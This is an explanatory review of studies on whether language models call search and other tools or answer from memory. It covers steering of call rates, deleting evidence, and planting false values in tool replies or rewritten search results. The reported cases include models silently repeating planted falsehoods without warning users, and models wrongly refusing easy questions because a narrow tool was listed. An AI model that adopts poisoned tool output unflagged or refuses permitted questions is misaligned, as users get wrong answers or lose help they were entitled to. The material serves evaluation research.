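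Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly answered only 29% of questions from the least popular tenth of PopQA, yet it searched for almost none of them. Chen and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to begin its response with a tool call, using 40 questions from each tenth, and found nearly the same likelihood across the popularity range. With so few questions in each tenth, the test could miss a slight trend, but popularity clearly wasn't what kept this model from searching, because it hardly ever searched for anything.

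Google's Gemma-4-E4B, by contrast, searched on 95% of 100 questions about rare subjects and 69% of 100 questions about popular ones. Similarly, when GPT-5 wrote bibliography entries, nearly all the tool calls it skipped were for highly cited papers. Popularity therefore affects whether some models call their tools, but not others.

On a mix of rare PopQA questions, arithmetic problems, and word and date puzzles, the tool-call rates of five models ranged from 7% for Qwen3-4B to 83% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from the same family. A model's general tendency to call tools can therefore matter far more than how popular the subject is.

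### Turning the call rate up and down

Chen and colleagues also found a way to change this readiness without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. The method, called steering, has three steps:

1. Rank a few thousand questions by how likely the model is to begin its response with a tool call.
2. Average the model's activations over the top tenth of each type of question, do the same for the bottom tenth, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers that represents the difference between being about to call a tool and being about to answer directly.
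3. Add a multiple of that list to the activations at one layer of the model while it runs. A positive multiple makes calls more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Steering raised Qwen3-4B's call rate on the mixed questions from 7% to 82%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. On PopQA, the added searches were mostly for questions about unpopular subjects, which the model was least likely to know. Its activations seem to contain some information about what it knows, even though that information barely affects its calls without steering.

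With a live search engine, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the rarest tenth of PopQA rose from 29% without searches to 56% at about 1.1 searches per question. Combining steering with a prompt that encouraged searching raised it to 58%. Skipping searches had therefore lowered this model's accuracy on rare subjects by about 27 points. The test included no popular subjects, so it doesn't show how skipping affects accuracy on those.

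Chen and colleagues ran the reverse test on Gemma by removing this component from its activations. Its search rate rose to 99% for rare subjects and 97% for popular ones, nearly eliminating the difference between them. Gemma's tendency to search less for popular subjects seems to work through the same component that sets how readily it calls the tool in general.

### Known facts, new facts and the wording of the question

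Some commercial models are more selective than Qwen3-4B or Gemma about when they call a tool. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions with widely known answers and 200 about details in news stories from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the widely known ones. With search switched off, all five models correctly answered at least 98.5% of the widely known questions, so skipping the search on those lost almost no accuracy.

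The two models recognised new facts partly from the wording of the questions. Of the news questions, 117 contained a phrase such as "recent" or a year from 2024 onwards, compared with one of the widely known questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1 on whether it searched and found the answer when it should. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on the news questions with such phrases but 0.57–0.58 on those without. A question about a little-known river contains no such phrase, so this selectivity may not help with rare subjects.

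The study is small, with a single run per question, and the prompts differed between models. For example, Grok's prompt included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini's did not. Mistral Small, which had the same instruction as Grok, searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information", so a missing call doesn't always mean the model answered from memory.

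A model's system instructions also affect how often it searches. Amani and colleagues swapped the published system instructions of three OpenAI models and reran their 1,000 prompts. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts; with those of GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478, about a quarter fewer. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. The choice of model made a larger difference than the instructions did.

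Rewording a question can change whether a model calls its tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, put each question to six open models in five wordings. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule and had a tool that returns the number. It called the tool and answered correctly under four wordings. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the wrong answer.

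On molecule questions like this one, the gap in accuracy between two models typically varied by 17 points across the five wordings when the models chose whether to call the tool, but by only 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. The study didn't test facts about popular subjects, but in any run where the model chooses, a call rate measured with one wording may not hold for another.

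### A tool can change answers without a call

Comparing a closed-book run with a free-choice run seems to assume that having a tool available doesn't change the answers a model gives without calling it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found that this assumption can fail badly. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and, for each question, gave the models a tool from the same subject that couldn't answer it. One geography question was "What is the capital of Australia?", and the tool looked up data about places, such as a city's current population.

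| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with the unneeded tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Without a tool, the six models gave 2,945 correct answers in 3,000 trials. With the unneeded tool available, they failed on 1,056 of those 2,945. Needless calls probably explain many of Llama's failures, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rarely called the tool. Flash-Lite could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when a weather tool was available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

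Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. When they added an instruction saying that tools are optional and don't restrict which questions the model may answer, accuracy rose to about 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, 84% for Llama and 64% for Flash-Lite, which supports their explanation. But the instruction also lowered GPT-OSS 20B's call rate from 94% to 72% on questions that required the tool.

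The models date from 2024 and 2025, each question ran once per condition, and the judge was itself a Gemini model. None of the ten tools was a web search engine, which isn't limited to a narrow subject and so may suppress fewer answers. Still, the drop from 99.4% to 23.4% is far too large to be noise.

A closed-book baseline shows that a model can answer a question from memory, but not that it will do so with a tool in the prompt. Flash-Lite did not call the tool in 461 of 500 trials and gave 117 correct answers in total. Even if all 117 came from trials without a call, it was right in only 25% of those trials, compared with the 99% or so expected from its closed-book score. An evaluator who saw only the closed-book and free-choice scores might attribute the drop to the tool's replies, although most trials had no reply.

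An extra run, in which the tool stays listed but the developer's settings forbid calls, can separate the two effects. The difference between this run and the closed-book run is the effect of the tool's description, and any further change when a call is forced comes from the call and its reply. Wu and colleagues largely avoided the problem by having the model first decide whether to use the tool and, if it chose not to, passing it the question directly. This makes their comparison cleaner but less like a deployed assistant, which usually answers with the tool descriptions still in its context.

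### The source of an answer after a call

The free-choice run shows how often the model skips the tool, and the forced-tool run gives a good estimate of how much accuracy it loses by skipping. For questions where the model does call the tool, the two scores show only in some cases whether the answer came from memory or from the tool.

| Closed-book | Forced call | Likely source of the answer after the call |
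|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The tool's reply, or a fact that the reply helped the model recall |
| Right | Wrong | A misleading reply, or confusion caused by the extra text |
| Right | Right | Memory or the reply |
| Wrong | Wrong | Memory or the reply, unless the wrong answer appears in only one of them |

A question can end up in the wrong row by chance, because a model may answer it correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Repeating each run several times makes this less likely.

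More repeats don't help with questions that a model gets right both with the tool off and with it forced on, which include most questions about well-known subjects. The five models that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested answered nearly all the widely known questions correctly without searching. If those answers stayed correct after a forced search, an evaluator could not tell from the scores whether they came from a page or from memory. The evaluator would have to change what the tool returns to find out.

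## Removing the evidence that a search would find

The simplest way to change what a search returns is to delete the pages that contain the answer and leave the search engine working. A correct answer then has to come from memory or a lucky guess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) combined this test with two others on search agents, models that search repeatedly and decide after each result what to look for next. The researchers concluded that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it, a habit they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. Their tests show that memory plays a large part in search. But in the deletion test, agents also abandoned answers they could have remembered, which wouldn't be expected if they simply relied on memory.

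### Answering BrowseComp from memory

Much of the study uses BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other clues. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers made sure that another person couldn't answer each question within ten minutes and that the models of the time couldn't answer it with or without browsing.

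Newer models can answer many of these questions without tools. The researchers gave six models four tries at each question and counted it as solved if at least one try was correct, a measure called pass@4. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp this way, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% of a Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. The other two benchmarks were GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, scores without tools ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

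These figures overstate what a model reliably knows. A model with a 14% chance of answering each question correctly on a single try would reach a pass@4 of about 45%. The closed-book prompt also told models to make their best guess when uncertain. HLE tests reasoning as well as knowledge, so a high closed-book score there is weak evidence about search. Tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points to three models' HLE scores, but on BrowseComp they added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which was 20.4% without them.

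Some answers may have leaked into the models' training data. The researchers argue that broad knowledge can produce such scores without any leak, but they didn't test for leaks. MiniMax has 230 billion weights, fewer than any other open model in the study, yet it outscored five larger ones, which solved only 20–26% of the questions closed-book. Leaked answers or training on similar questions could explain this, so a test for leaks would be useful.

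Agents can also come across leaked answers while searching. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more unintended solutions. That correction doesn't measure how many answers a model has memorised. Memorised benchmark answers and general knowledge both come from memory, but only general knowledge would help the model with other questions.

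### Searching when the answer isn't there

To control what a search could find, the researchers used the fixed document collection from *BrowseComp-Plus*. Chen, Ma and colleagues built it because results from live search engines are hard to reproduce. It covers 830 of the questions and holds about 100,000 documents, with labels on those that support each answer. Some are "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help answer the question.

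The researchers deleted every supporting document and kept the rest, so the agents could still search but could not find the evidence. They did not report a matching run with the supporting documents left in, but Liu and Zhu (2026) tested three of the same models on the full collection in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. The last column shows those results.

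| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Supporting documents deleted (pass@4) | Full collection (one try) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | – |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 74.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 68.6% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | – |

Every model did worse with a search engine that couldn't help than with no search engine. GLM 5.1 failed on at least 60% of the questions it could answer closed-book, and Kimi K2.6 on at least 91%, whereas a model that answered from memory whatever its searches returned would have scored about the same with and without the search engine. These shares assume that both scores cover the same questions. They may not, because the study gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's closed-book score as 20.4% on BrowseComp but 22.5% in this comparison.

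Two different kinds of agent would score close to zero once the pages are removed. One guesses an answer, searches for support and drops the guess if it finds none. The other has no answer in mind and takes one from the pages it reads. Whether a model gives its remembered answer can therefore depend on a search confirming it, even though the answer didn't come from the search.

Liu and Zhu found a similar dependence on evidence without deleting anything. They compared six agents on 366 questions for which some agents retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer and others did not. Agents that retrieved such a document were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Memory may still have shaped the queries, though. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their comparison can't separate skill at writing queries from the knowledge that goes into them.

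### What replaced the remembered answers

*LiveBrowseComp* suggests that unhelpful results pull agents away from correct answers. But it reports only whether each answer was correct, so it counts a refusal to answer the same as a wrong answer.

The instructions alone could have caused many refusals. Without tools, the prompt told models to commit to a best guess. With search, the prompt for most models told them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed both instructions would guess without tools and hold back with search, even if it remembered the same facts both times.

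Unhelpful documents can also make models refuse to answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested four open models, giving each one questions from the same collection that it had answered wrongly without tools. In most runs, they included the model's earlier answer in the conversation. They supplied either no documents or on-topic documents that didn't contain the answer.

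| Model | Abstained with no documents | Abstained with unhelpful documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.0% | 31.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Gemma and Qwen3.5 abstained far more often when given unhelpful documents, while the other two models hardly changed. The models had got all these questions wrong, so the result shows how readily they stop answering but not how often they abandon a correct answer.

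Some agents may have run out of steps or tokens before they settled on an answer. The LiveBrowseComp researchers stopped each run after 250 steps or 256,000 tokens and then asked for a final answer, but they don't report how many runs reached either limit. In a smaller experiment, Pagadala and colleagues put a passage with the answer in Nemotron's prompt. In 19 of 51 runs, the model still searched until it reached its 20-round limit and then returned nothing. Deleting the supporting documents probably makes more runs reach their limit, since Liu and Zhu found that failed runs were two to three times as long as successful ones.

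The remaining documents could also have misled the agents. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a document for each query, and tested twelve systems. When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, gave wrong answers 79% of the time, up from about 20% with good documents. Systems built on GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano mostly abstained or used up their 100 searches instead. The average score with deleted documents could therefore combine wrong answers, abstentions and runs that used up their searches.

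However, models sometimes still answer from memory. When every document was on topic but false, GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 60% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, an older benchmark based on Wikipedia. Almost no answers were correct in the same test on BrowseComp-Plus, but Rousseau and colleagues found that their systems could answer hardly any of those questions closed-book either. HotpotQA's facts are more widely known, so models may recall them with more confidence.

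A model's confidence also affects whether giving up an answer is a mistake. LiveBrowseComp argues that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its searches find no support. But pass@4 counts a question as solved even if three of the four answers were wrong. If a model is right only one time in four, a user may be better off if it abstains.

Repeating the test with a search engine that returns nothing and the closed-book instruction to guess would help separate these explanations. If scores recovered to closed-book levels, the instructions or the misleading documents would have caused the drop, not the act of searching. Changing only the instructions or only the search results would then show which mattered more.

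### Where the queries came from

In the third test, the researchers traced where the key information in each of the agents' search queries had first appeared. They counted a query as model-originated if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* puts the later share at 70–80%, judging from the study's chart.

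*SciExplore* (2026) likewise describes agents that, on scientific questions, guess an entity from memory and then search mainly to confirm or refute the guess. But a model-originated query isn't necessarily an attempt to confirm a belief. In one of Liu and Zhu's examples, Kimi K2.6 had to identify a place from clues such as the height of its capitol building and the year its governor married, and then name a bird. It searched for one candidate after another, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and checked each against the clues until it reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird. The candidates probably came from memory, so many of these queries would count as model-originated, but Kimi found the answer by elimination.

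GLM 5.1's attempt at the same question looks much more like confirmation. It misread one clue, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, explained away every clue that didn't fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Counting where the queries came from can't distinguish these two searches.

LiveBrowseComp also measured how often agents used supporting evidence after retrieving it, meaning that the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. These rates are not directly comparable with Liu and Zhu's finding that agents were right 73.8% of the time when they retrieved a sufficient document, because LiveBrowseComp counts each retrieval and Liu and Zhu count questions. An agent may retrieve supporting documents several times during a search and need to use them only once.

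Pagadala and colleagues tested more directly whether models stick to their earlier answers. They showed each model its own earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence, and passages that contained the right one. Gemma repeated its wrong answer only 0.6% of the time, Qwen3.5 2.1% and GPT-OSS-120B 3.0%, but Nemotron did so 27.5% of the time. When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the right answer, 82% of the answers the four models gave repeated the earlier one. Three of the four models thus kept an earlier answer mainly when nothing contradicted it.

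Before a search agent can use contradicting evidence, it has to open a page that contains it, and this may be the harder step. When Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by a further 35 points. An agent that appears to keep its own guess despite the evidence may therefore never have read the page with the correct answer.

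### Questions about the past 90 days

To measure search without help from memory, the researchers built a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated sources on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The researchers filtered out prominent events because models might learn of them quickly through later training.

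Writers then combined the recent facts with older clues. One question describes a film about diaspora and the search for home, made by two production companies, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. Three other people tried to solve each question by web search, and the researchers dropped the question if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and rejected the question if they found a replacement for every recent page.

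Every model scored below 2% without tools. All eleven models scored well below their BrowseComp results when they had tools. These scores are averages over four tries, not pass@4, so they can't be compared directly with the closed-book scores above.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
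| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The study reports a drop of roughly 25–40 points, but the drops in its own scores range from 13.8 to 35.8 and average about 29. It also concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

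The evidence for a broad reshuffle is weak. Much of the change in ranking comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rises from last place to sixth. Without it, the rank correlation calculated from the table is about 0.92. Its older scores may also come from a different set-up, since the 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH exactly match the figures that *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took from the developers' published reports.

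### Were the new questions harder?

Harder questions could explain the drop, but the new questions are unlikely to be much harder for people. The researchers asked a separate group of people to attempt questions from both benchmarks by web search, with at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, and took similar amounts of time.

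The questions could still be harder for agents. *SciExplore* notes that human experts tend to refine searches with structured filters, whereas agents often guess and check. Several of LiveBrowseComp's sources are databases of films, games or software vulnerabilities. A person might filter their entries by date, while an agent might type queries into a general search engine. GPT-5's results on the newest papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's bibliography study suggest that search engines may also cover new pages less well. The LiveBrowseComp researchers used only one search service and acknowledge that its coverage may affect the scores.

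If the loss of memory explained most of the drop, models that could answer more questions from memory should have dropped further. MiniMax's closed-book score was about twice that of the five other models in the deletion test, but its 32.4-point drop was smaller than GLM 5.1's and close to those of both Kimi models. Some of the questions MiniMax answered closed-book may have been ones it would have solved by searching anyway.

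Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with automatically written questions that rely on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. GLM-5 scored 39.2% with tools, compared with a published 62.0% on BrowseComp. But Wang and colleagues allowed only 40 tool calls per question, so a low score on new facts can reflect this limit as well as the model being unable to answer from memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 16.5% at its maximum thinking effort, where it exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%.

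Search length also gives some support to the idea that agents confirm what they remember. On BrowseComp, agents solved a cluster of questions within very few rounds, but on LiveBrowseComp that cluster largely disappeared. One would expect quick successes from an agent that already suspects the answer and searches once or twice to check it, but they could also come from questions whose clues lead straight to a well-indexed page. The researchers could test this by checking whether the questions a model solves quickly are the ones it can answer closed-book.

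## Planting a false value in the tool's reply

An evaluator can make the tool return a specific answer that differs from the one the model remembers, then check which of the two appears in the final answer. This directly tests whether the final answer depends on the tool's reply, whereas deleting the evidence gives the model no competing answer to follow.

### One question and its possible outcomes

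The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question in a closed-book run and record the answer.
2. Choose a planted value. It should be false, of the right type, and different from the recorded answer.
3. Ask the question again with the tool available, and make the tool return the planted value.
4. Check whether the model called the tool, and compare its final answer with both values.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) includes one such trial in full. The model was asked which actor played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. In the closed-book run, it correctly answered Harry Morgan. The tool then returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, and the model changed its answer to match. The table shows this outcome and four others that the same question could produce.

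| Outcome | Called the tool | Final answer | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the tool | No | Harry Morgan | Memory |
| Follows the tool | Yes | McLean Stevenson | The reply |
| Keeps the remembered value | Yes | Harry Morgan | Memory |
| Gives a third value | Yes | Alan Alda | Unclear |
| Reports the conflict | Yes | The tool returned McLean Stevenson, but Harry Morgan seems right | Both |

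A third value, one that matches neither the model's closed-book answer nor the tool's reply, can be correct. When both of those were wrong, between 0.7% and 5.3% of the MemToC answers were still correct, depending on the model. The models had presumably stored those facts but failed to recall them in the closed-book run.

The follow rate is the share of answers that repeat the planted value, counting only questions on which the model called the tool. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, skips the tool on 40 and repeats the planted value on 45 of the other 60. Its follow rate is 45/60, or 75%. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 45%, which wrongly suggests that the model rejected most of the planted values it saw, when it rejected at most 15 of the 60. But the follow rate leaves out the 40 questions on which the model never saw a planted value, so an evaluator has to report those skips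 separately.

Skipped calls can also bias the sample. If the model skips the tool on the facts it knows best, the other 60 questions cover facts it remembers less well, so its follow rate on them is little evidence of how it treats famous subjects. Forcing a tool call on every question avoids this.

Without a planted false value, a model that skips the tool can appear to have used it, because its remembered answer can match the tool's. In a side experiment, Varlamov and colleagues scored trials in which the two values matched. Mistral 7B's answers agreed with the tool in 88.5% of these trials, but it had called the tool in only 38.5%.

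### Earlier tests with altered passages

Researchers first ran this kind of test without tools, by pasting an altered passage into the prompt. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models strongly preferred what they had learned in training, but Jian Xie and colleagues (2023) found that models could favor either their training or the passage, depending on how the passage was framed.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured what affects whether a model answers from a document or from memory. They took 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in the accompanying document by varying amounts. When only the remembered answer was right, the share of responses that followed the document ranged from 31% for Claude Opus to 63% for GPT-3.5. Models followed the document less often as its value moved further from the truth, and more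 often when they had given their own answer a low probability.

One of their examples shows the first effect. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave a plausible false dose of 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

### Skipping against ignoring the reply

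In those tests the passage was always in the prompt, whereas *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) let the model decide whether to call a tool. The benchmark has 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that need a tool, and the tool's reply contradicts a value the model has probably memorised. For example, the tool gives a share price as $247.83 when the training data would suggest about $180. Another 250 tasks, such as explaining a financial concept, need no tool. After deciding whether to call, each model wrote its answer with further calls forbidden.

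These are seven of the 19 models. The last column is the number of answers that used the reply correctly, divided by the number of tasks on which the model called the tool. It slightly underestimates the follow rate because it leaves out answers that repeated the planted value but added invented details.

| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Called it but ignored the reply | Called a tool on tasks that need none | Used the reply, among calls |
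|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% | 60% |

All 19 models skipped the tool call on some tasks, at rates from 11.8% to 28.5%. Apart from the two Llama models, none ignored the tool's reply on more than 5.5% of tasks. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the call more often than it ignored the reply, so if the wrong answers here came from memory, most of them came before the model had seen any reply.

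The Llama models called tools almost regardless of need, yet their skip rates on the 750 tasks that need a tool were ordinary. The two figures count calls differently. Any call counts against a model on tasks that need no tool, but on the other 750 the call must be valid, and both automated judges also required it to go to the expected tool. Llama-3.1-8B may therefore have made many calls that the benchmark recorded as skips.

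The skip rates also include refusals and calls that the model wrote out as plain text, so they don't measure only answers from memory. Two smaller models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no clean calls, but in several cases they wrote answers that began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible figures.

Ignored replies are equally hard to attribute. Soni did not record closed-book answers, and warns that "memorised prior" describes the task design, not where a value came from inside the model. An answer that leaves out the planted value might be a memory, a guess or a generic reply with no figure. By a stricter automatic check, the median model ignored 12.2% of replies in finance but 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices compete with the tool's. However, the check marks any answer without the expected value as a failure, and the raters agreed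 least often in finance, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

The instructions probably made the model ignore the tool's reply less often. The finance prompt calls the reply "ground truth" and forbids replacing it with a remembered value. A follow rate above 90% under that prompt mainly shows that the model follows instructions, and doesn't show what it would do without them.

### When the remembered answer is on record

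MemToC includes the closed-book answers that ToolFailBench lacks. Varlamov and colleagues used 542 factual questions with short answers, about half of them on history, film and family relationships. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights first had to give their best guess from memory. Each model then received the question again with a tool's reply that was either correct or false. The false values were deliberately close to the truth. When the answer was a person, the false value was usually another real person of the same sex, occupation and citizenship, born within 45 years of the right one. The prompt told the model that it had already called the tool, so it could not skip the call.

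| Model | Kept a correct answer against a false reply | Followed a correct reply when its own answer was wrong | Repeated a false reply when its own answer was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |

The models gave the tool's answer nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong. (One of the five, a Llama without instruction training, gave too few usable answers under some wordings to compare.) Similarly, in a single test, a 70-billion-weight Llama kept its correct answer 21% of the time. Two annotators read 120 responses to false replies and found none in which the model acknowledged that the reply disagreed with its own answer.

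However, these models may have had little confidence in their remembered answers. They answered only 67 to 162 of the 542 questions correctly from memory, depending on the model and the wording, and some of those answers must have been guesses, because the prompt didn't allow "I don't know". When a pilot version did allow it, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 104 of 107 questions. Such low confidence would make a model more likely to accept what a tool returns. MemToC therefore shows how small models treat facts they can barely recall, and its 6.5–17.1% shouldn't be taken as the strength of memory for famous subjects.

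The scoring method can change the result as much as the choice of model. Varlamov and colleagues first extracted the value each model had settled on and then compared it with the tool's. When they rescored a pilot run with a common measure of word overlap, the follow rate fell from 0.47 to 0.06, though the answers were the same. The measure, token-level F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the expected value with the share of the expected value's words that appear in the answer:

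F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The response "McLean Stevenson played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in M\*A\*S\*H" has nine words, two of which match the planted value. Precision is 2/9, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.36. A scorer that required an F1 of 0.5 would wrongly record that the model had not followed the tool, because the model answered in a full sentence.

### Planting values in live search results

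Larger and newer models also follow false replies, but less uniformly. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a real search engine. The models wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly, but another model rewrote the results to assert a false answer before the tested models saw them. The researchers counted only runs in which the planted value appeared in a reply.

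| Planted value | Example for Germany's chancellor | Average follow rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 41–83% |
| Invented | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 21–50% |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% | 5–20% |

The same models followed the planted value 68% or 13% of the time, depending only on which falsehood the researchers planted. It is odd that any model would name "11" as chancellor, but every result the rewriting model had altered supported that answer, and a model that searched again to check would find the same claim.

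Many of the plausible values, such as Scholz, were once correct, which makes them flawed evidence about memory. A model whose training ended while Scholz was in office may remember his name, so an answer that repeats it could come from memory or from the tool's reply. A planted value therefore has to differ from both the true value and the one the model remembers.

Yang and colleagues avoid most of this problem with a second measure, which covers only questions the model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. On those questions, the 14 models still adopted the plausible false value 56.4% of the time on average. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 21.3%. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had rates of 33–40%. These models kept a known answer more often than not, which the MemToC models hardly ever did.

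Some models gave the planted value even for very stable facts. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered results. Models rarely told the user about such a conflict. Across web search and a second tool that runs code, only 4.2% of the answers containing a planted value included a warning.

### Tools that make their own mistakes

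Two other studies used disagreements caused by ordinary tool or model errors instead of planting false values. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had seven models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge twice, once when told to use only memory and once when told to use only tools. The two answers differed on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for a small Llama model adapted for tool use. The paper reports an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates it lists average about 40%.

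Each model then had to choose between its two answers. GPT-4o ended up wrong 41.7% of the time when only memory was right and 41.9% of the time when only the tool-based answer was right, so it had no clear preference for either source. The three weakest models gave up a correct remembered answer for a wrong tool-based one at most 0.2% of the time. Trusting memory made sense for them. For the small Llama, only memory was right on 38.1% of all questions and only the tool-based answer was right on 1.2%, presumably because the model used its tools badly.

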